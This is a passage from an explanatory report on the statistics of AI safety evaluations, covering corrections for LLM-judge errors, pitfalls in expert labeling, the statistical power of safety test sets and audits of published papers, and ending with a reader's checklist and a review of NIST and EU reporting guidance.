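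In a test on biology questions, one model (Gemma 3) was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another (Qwen 2.5). The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and its raw scores put Gemma 13 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction using the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers made the error worse, putting Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). PPI++ with labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate of 15 points was too large, and its interval of 6 to 24 excluded the true difference. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions into labeled and unlabeled, so chance may explain part of that miss.

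Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and a confidence interval for the difference. To justify a shared correction, evaluators have to show that the judge's error rates differ too little between models to matter, and an interval that includes zero does not show this. On mathematics questions, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind when the models were practically equal. Showing that the difference is small enough requires expert labels for each model, which removes much of the reduction in expert labeling.

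Reusing expert labels is safer when the judge changes and the tested model stays the same. The evaluators can run the new judge on the replies the experts already labeled and calculate a new correction. But if they try several judges or prompts and keep the one that agrees best with those labels, they need fresh labels for the correction.

### Ways the correction can fail

The experts have to label a random subset. Suppose that, in the example with 2,000 replies, they check only the 160 that the judge flagged and find that 96 are harmless. The average difference between expert and judge is then −60%. The judge flagged none of the unlabeled replies, so its average score on them is 0%, and PPI gives an impossible harm rate of −60%. In practice, sampling mistakes are usually less obvious, such as labeling mostly borderline or short replies. In Arawjo's simulations of nonrandom labeling, the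 corrected paired t-test still had a false-positive rate near 5% on average, but another corrected test's rate reached 59% in the worst setting.

Evaluators can still oversample flagged replies if they weight the labels to correct for the oversampling. Dobi and colleagues measure their labeler's error rates on items drawn with the same selection probabilities as the main sample, because a convenience sample would give the wrong rates. They also use recent labels, since a model update or a change in content can alter the error rates.

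For a paired comparison of two systems, the experts have to label both systems' replies to the same randomly chosen prompts. If they label each system's replies to different prompts, the labels don't show how the judge's errors affect the difference between the systems on a single prompt.

Tuning the judge on the same labels used for the correction makes the judge look more accurate than it is. When evaluators adjust the judge's prompt to fix a disagreement with the experts, they remove that error from the labeled subset, but it may still be common in the rest of the data. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments like these to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. Evaluators should set aside separate labels for tuning before they look at any of the data.

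Perfect agreement on a small subset can be misleading even without tuning. The judge in the example disagrees with the experts on 5.4% of replies, so it has a 19% chance of agreeing with them on all of 30 randomly chosen replies and a 44% chance on all of 15. When this happens, the correction is zero and the usual formula adds no uncertainty for the judge's errors. With 2,000 replies, the estimated harm rate would be 8%, plus or minus about 1.2 points, although the true rate is 3.75%. Requiring at least 15 labels doesn't prevent this when disagreements are rare.

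Evalstats doesn't yet guard against it either. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary replies to the labeled set for each condition, one the judge wrongly flags and one it misses, and disclosing that they were added. This leaves the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

The correction also assumes that the expert labels are correct, so it reproduces any errors in them. Zhang and colleagues checked their human review by having two people independently look for defects in 80 conversations from the ordering chatbot. The first found defects in 15 conversations and the second in 9, including 8 that both identified. Seven of their eight disagreements were real defects that one of them had missed. Correcting a judge with the second person's labels would have underestimated the defect rate.

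## How often published safety evaluations are underpowered

Nobody knows what share of published AI safety evaluations are underpowered, because no published audit of safety or alignment research appears to have measured it. An audit would have to sample papers, decide what size of effect would matter in each one, and calculate whether the study could have detected it.

Researchers have instead checked three related things: whether papers report uncertainty at all, whether popular test sets are large enough to detect a stated effect, and whether claims that there is no danger or no difference rest on enough data. A paper can do well on one and badly on another. For example, a study of 20 hazards that correctly reports a very wide interval is still underpowered, while a test with 50,000 prompts may have plenty of power even if it reports no error bars.

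### How many papers report uncertainty

The largest audit, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), covers language-model benchmarks in general. The audit started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search and a language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 16.0% of those used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

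Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concerned alignment, so the figure for safety papers could be higher or lower. The 16.0% is also inexact. A second reviewer repeated the work on 46 papers, and chance-corrected agreement averaged 0.524 across 30 questions, which on a yes-or-no question means the two reviewers agreed on 76% of papers. If reviewers made mistakes equally often in both directions, each would be wrong on about 14% of papers, and a true share of 3% would produce an observed 16%. The real error is probably smaller, because checking whether a paper has error bars is easier than answering many of the other questions, such as whether experts dispute its definitions.

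A published interval may also be less informative than it seems, because the standard formulas treat the test items as a random sample of some larger set. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their items at random.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) use the share of pass/fail outcomes as their main or only measure. They object mostly because this measure ignores how severe each failure is. Using a pass/fail rate isn't a statistical weakness, since it is one of the easiest results to put an interval around. They also write that safety benchmarks typically report point estimates without confidence intervals, but they give no percentage.

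The closest thing to an audit of alignment papers is a pilot study of ten in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026). Nine of the ten papers discussed remaining risks or limitations in some depth (90%, Wilson interval 60% to 98%). None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim (0%, interval 0% to 28%). In a separate audit of eight alignment papers, Navaie found almost no structured or quantified statements of uncertainty. Alignment researchers may therefore describe the limits of their work in words much more often than in numbers. But Navaie coded the ten papers alone, and none of the pilot's five features covers whether a paper reports confidence intervals or has enough statistical power. The full study will have at least 30 papers and two coders.

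AI companies' reports often omit the counts needed to estimate uncertainty. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about leading models, from OpenAI's GPT-4 report of 2023 to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 of May 2025. Only one result in the nine documents came with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials, and none came with information about how strongly the trials were related. Kaur calls this review preliminary, and it doesn't cover reports published since then.

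### Whether test sets are large enough

Evaluators rarely choose a benchmark's size to reach a particular power. According to *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), they usually inherit it from an existing dataset.

In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) estimated how often language-processing comparisons were underpowered before today's chatbots. They examined claims of improvement from 14 papers that used GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues used the other papers' results to predict the size of each improvement and how often the two models would agree. By these estimates, only 46% of the improvements had adequate power. On the smallest test, which had 147 examples, a new model had to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for the comparison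 to have 80% power, but the average claimed improvement was 1.7 points. The best existing model already scored 94.5%, so a new one would have needed a nearly perfect score to reach 80% power.

Kaur made a similar calculation for eight safety test sets. The question was whether each one could detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1% to 0.5%, if evaluators ran it on two models. The power for four of them was:

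| Test set | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% |

None of the eight test sets reached 80% power, which would take about 3,680 prompts per model with a one-sided test and 4,670 with a two-sided one. Half of them had enough power to detect a drop from 8% to 4% in the rate of a more common harm. The usual formula gives about 435 prompts per model for that drop, so AdvBench is large enough and HarmBench is slightly too small.

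These figures describe what a test of a given size could detect under assumed harm rates. The calculation uses only the number of prompts in each test set. XSTest's 250 prompts are actually harmless requests that test whether a model refuses too much, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur acknowledges both problems and says the exact percentages depend on the assumed rates.

The calculation also treats the two models' results as independent, although evaluators would normally give both models the same prompts. A paired test could need far fewer prompts. In the best case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model also fails, so the models differ on 0.5% of prompts, always in the safer model's favor. An exact one-sided McNemar test then needs at least five such differences to reach significance, and about 1,340 prompts give an 80% chance of seeing that many. If the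 models' failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't help and the test again needs about 3,700 prompts. Even the best case requires more than twice as many prompts as AdvBench has.

Power depends on the assumed effect. With AdvBench's 520 prompts per model, a test has 23% power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, but about 67% for a fall from 1% to 0.1% and 86% for a fall from 8% to 4%. Calling AdvBench "underpowered" is therefore incomplete without naming the effect. The same prompts can also be enough to set an upper bound on the harm rate, since a test with no failures excludes a rate of 1%.

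### Whether negative claims have enough data

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests for the absence of a dangerous capability to published evaluation data. They report that "several widely-cited evaluations" with negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Their abstract doesn't give the number of evaluations they examined, so we can't calculate from it what share were underpowered. Whether an evaluation counts as underpowered also depends on how one translates the policy claim into a threshold. A hundred trials without a success can exclude a success rate of 3% but not 1%, and a claim such as "the model does not provide meaningful help" is compatible with either threshold.

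Singh's audit has a clear denominator, but it concerns compressed language models rather than safety. Singh searched method papers, official model cards and software vendors' documentation for statements that a compressed model performs as well as the original, using a list of trigger phrases fixed in advance. The search found 17 claims, and 16 met the inclusion rule. None of the 16 had an equivalence margin set in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six cited a measured result. The sources released no item-by-item results for the tasks in these claims, so outsiders could not run a paired test.

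Yet most of the samples Singh could assess were reasonably large. Eleven sources gave enough information for a calculation, and ten of them used enough questions for a margin of 2 points. The eleventh, the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions but needed 2,010. Singh's requirement is somewhat lenient because it gives only about 60% power to show equivalence. Reaching 80% power would require nearly 40% more questions in each case, and some of the ten might then fall short.

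Every claim in Singh's sample lacked a margin, but not every claim lacked sufficient data. In expert-labeled safety evaluations, too little data is probably the more common problem. Compression researchers can score thousands of existing questions automatically, whereas a safety team may have to pay three physicians to read every example. Singh also warns that 16 claims from three kinds of source do not show how common any of these faults is in the wider literature.

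### What it would take to measure the rate

Some safety evaluations are underpowered, such as the steering study by Basu and colleagues. To learn how common this is, auditors would need a random sample of safety papers. For each paper, they would identify the main claim, count the examples that bear on it, and calculate the power to detect effect sizes chosen before reading the results.

About 97 papers would be enough to estimate the underpowered share to within 10 percentage points. With 30 papers, the minimum for Navaie's full study, the margin would be about 18 points. The auditors should report the share for several effect sizes, since evaluations large enough to detect 20-point gains may be too small to detect 5-point ones. They would also need to say how they handled papers that omit the necessary counts, because dropping those papers would probably make the field look better than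 it is.

### Why power from the observed effect adds nothing

Some researchers calculate power after a study by assuming that the true effect equals the one they observed. Card and colleagues advise against this. The resulting figure, often called observed power, is just another way of writing the p-value.

Suppose a two-sided test gives p = 0.05, so the observed effect is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If that were the true effect, half of all repeated studies would land above the cutoff, which makes the observed power 50%. A result with p = 0.24 always has an observed power of about 22%, whether the study had 50 examples or 50,000. Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below roughly 50%, and explaining a null result by its "low observed power" only restates that it wasn't significant.

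With the truthfulness vector at strength 1, Qwen gained five hazards and lost five. The observed effect is zero, so power calculated from it is 5%, the test's nominal false-positive rate, for any number of hazards. A more useful calculation starts from an effect that would matter, such as a change of 5 points. With 144 hazards and the 7% discordance observed here, the power to detect that change is about 63%.

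### How low power exaggerates significant findings

Low power makes real effects easy to miss and inflates the estimates of those that researchers do find. Suppose a method truly raises sensitivity by 5 points, and the study's standard error is also 5 points. The result is significant only if the estimate is at least 9.8 points (1.96 standard errors) from zero, which happens in 17% of such studies. Any significant gain is therefore at least about twice the true gain, and the average significant gain is 12.5 points.

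The table shows how this changes with the number of hazards in a paired comparison. It assumes a true gain of 5 points and discordance of 16%, as in the best steering result.

| Hazards | Standard error | Power | Smallest significant gain | Average significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 5.0 points | 17% | 9.8 points | 12.5 points |
| 144 | 3.3 points | 32% | 6.5 points | 8.7 points |
| 256 | 2.5 points | 52% | 4.9 points | 6.9 points |
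| 500 | 1.8 points | 80% | 3.5 points | 5.6 points |

The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. The average estimate across all studies, significant or not, would be the correct 5 points. If journals accept only the significant studies, or a team writes up only the methods that "worked", readers see the inflated estimates.

Card and colleagues give an example in which people compare two chatbots and 65% of the population prefers chatbot B. A study with 100 people detects this preference more than 80% of the time, while a study with 25 people detects it about 30% of the time. The smaller study's result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 people choose B, so every significant finding in favor of B overestimates the preference, at 72% or more. With 100 people, 61 choosing B is enough, so a significant result can be above or below the true 65%.

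The steering result in the running example, a gain of 10.4 points from 144 hazards, may well be exaggerated in this way. If the true gain were 5 points, about a third of such studies would find a significant improvement, and those improvements would average 8.7 points. Nobody can correct the estimate exactly, because the size of the exaggeration depends on the true effect, which is unknown. An interval whose lower end is close to zero is a warning sign, because a slightly smaller estimate would not have been significant.

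Low power also makes it more likely that a significant finding is entirely false. Suppose researchers test 100 safety methods, of which 20 work and 80 do nothing. With 80% power, they find 16 of the 20 that work. About 2 of the 80 useless methods also show significant improvements by chance, so 89% of the significant improvements are real. With 17% power, they find only 3 or 4 of the working methods but still get about 2 false positives, so the share that are real falls to about 63%.

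### A checklist for reading one paper

A reader can judge most small evaluations with a calculator and the counts in the paper.

1. **Find the exact claim.** Take the strongest sentence in the abstract and decide what it asserts: a minimum sensitivity, a maximum harm rate, a difference between two methods, or no difference. Then check that the experiment tested that claim. A result for overall accuracy doesn't support a sentence about missed hazards.
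2. **Count the examples that bear on it.** Only the hazards matter for sensitivity, and only the changed results for McNemar's test. If a paper gives percentages without counts, try to recover the counts from the sample size.
3. **Look for related examples.** Ask how many different patients, templates, categories or opening prompts the set contains. A thousand answers to 20 prompts may provide little more information about new prompts than 20 answers do.
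4. **Calculate the interval yourself.** Use the Wilson formula for a share, and 3 divided by the number of trials if there were no failures.
5. **Work out what the study could have detected.** For a comparison, multiply the full width of the 95% interval by 0.7. This gives the approximate difference that a two-sided test had 80% power to detect. In the study of ChatGPT Health, the interval for the difference between Black and white patients ran from −8 to +14 points, a width of 22. The study could therefore reliably detect only a difference of about 15 points, which is larger than the 14.3% error rate for white patients.
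6. **Check the comparison.** See whether both methods ran on the same examples, whether the researchers tested the method directly against its control, and whether they chose the best setting on the same data that they report.
7. **For a claim of no difference, look for the margin.** If the researchers set none in advance, find the end of the 90% interval that is farther from zero and decide whether you could accept a difference of that size.
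8. **Ask who checked the labels and the scoring.** Look for the number of experts, their agreement before discussion, and a comparison of any automatic scorer with human judgments. Singh raised one model's measured accuracy on mathematics questions from 23.2% to 56.6% by changing only the rule that extracts the final answer from the text. The model's output was identical in both cases.
9. **Redo one calculation.** Errors are common enough to make this worthwhile. Yu and colleagues estimate how often a model would comply with harmful requests in real use by multiplying the share of requests it doesn't refuse by how common such requests are. For violence and extremism, their inputs are a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%, which give 0.15%, but they report 1.15%. For sexual content, the inputs give 0.90%, and they report 0.12%. With the corrected figures, sexual content and not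 violence is the most frequent of their four categories.

A paper that fails one of these checks may still be useful. For instance, if it reports the counts and its examples are independent, a reader can correct an overconfident conclusion. Missing counts are more serious because a reader can't recover them.

### What reporting standards ask for

Official guidance covers parts of this list. NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft of its AI 800-2 guidelines in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes them as voluntary guidelines for automated benchmark tests. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. In AI 800-3, a companion report on statistical models, NIST recommends that evaluators state whether a score describes the benchmark's own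 questions or similar new ones, and disclose the assumptions behind the calculation. Both recommendations make the first and fourth checks easier.

In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to use power analysis to judge whether a benchmark has enough items. It also recommends balancing power against cost when choosing the number of items and trials, and comparing automatic scores with human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance covers only automated tests, mostly of capabilities. It excludes red-team testing, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, assessments that require specialist expertise, trials of how much a model helps people, and the interpretation of results. Most expert-labeled safety evaluations therefore fall outside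 its scope.

Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity means that the result is sound for the conditions of the test, which is harder to establish with a small sample. External validity means that the result carries over to real use, which is harder to establish with artificial examples. These three requirements do not by themselves set a level of power or an equivalence margin. Reproducibility does not protect against low power, because another team could run the same 20 hazards on the same model, get the same score, and still know no more about the model's sensitivity to new hazards.

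Guidance on human trials is at an earlier stage. On November 24, 2026, the agency requested comments on another draft, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced. Advice on sample size would help such trials, since the Active Site trial of novices in the laboratory had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

Singh's proposed standard requires researchers who claim equivalence to declare a margin, run the paired test at that margin, report how many individual results changed as well as the net difference, compare the sample size with the number required, and release the result for every item. Releasing the results is easy because those for a few thousand items fit in a file of a few megabytes. A medical team that can't publish patients' messages could still release an anonymous row for each case with its category, expert label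 and each system's verdict. Readers could use such a file to calculate the paired intervals missing from the steering study's comparisons with random controls.

Kaur's template for red-team tests with no failures is much longer, with 22 fields for each category of harm. They include the unit that counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of answers per prompt, the correlation within groups of prompts, and the smallest effect the evaluators planned to detect. Despite its label, the "observed power" field refers to power against that planned effect, so it avoids the circular calculation described above.

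Kaur writes that laboratories already hold all the data the template requires. This is true of the counts but doubtful for the procedure's success rates against unsafe and acceptable models, which are hard to measure. A shorter template with only the counts, the grouping of prompts, the interval and the planned effect would be easier for companies to adopt and would provide most of what the checklist needs.

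The template's final field is for harms so rare that no feasible number of prompts could provide the required evidence of safety. Kaur asks evaluators to say so for each such category and to name the other evidence they rely on.
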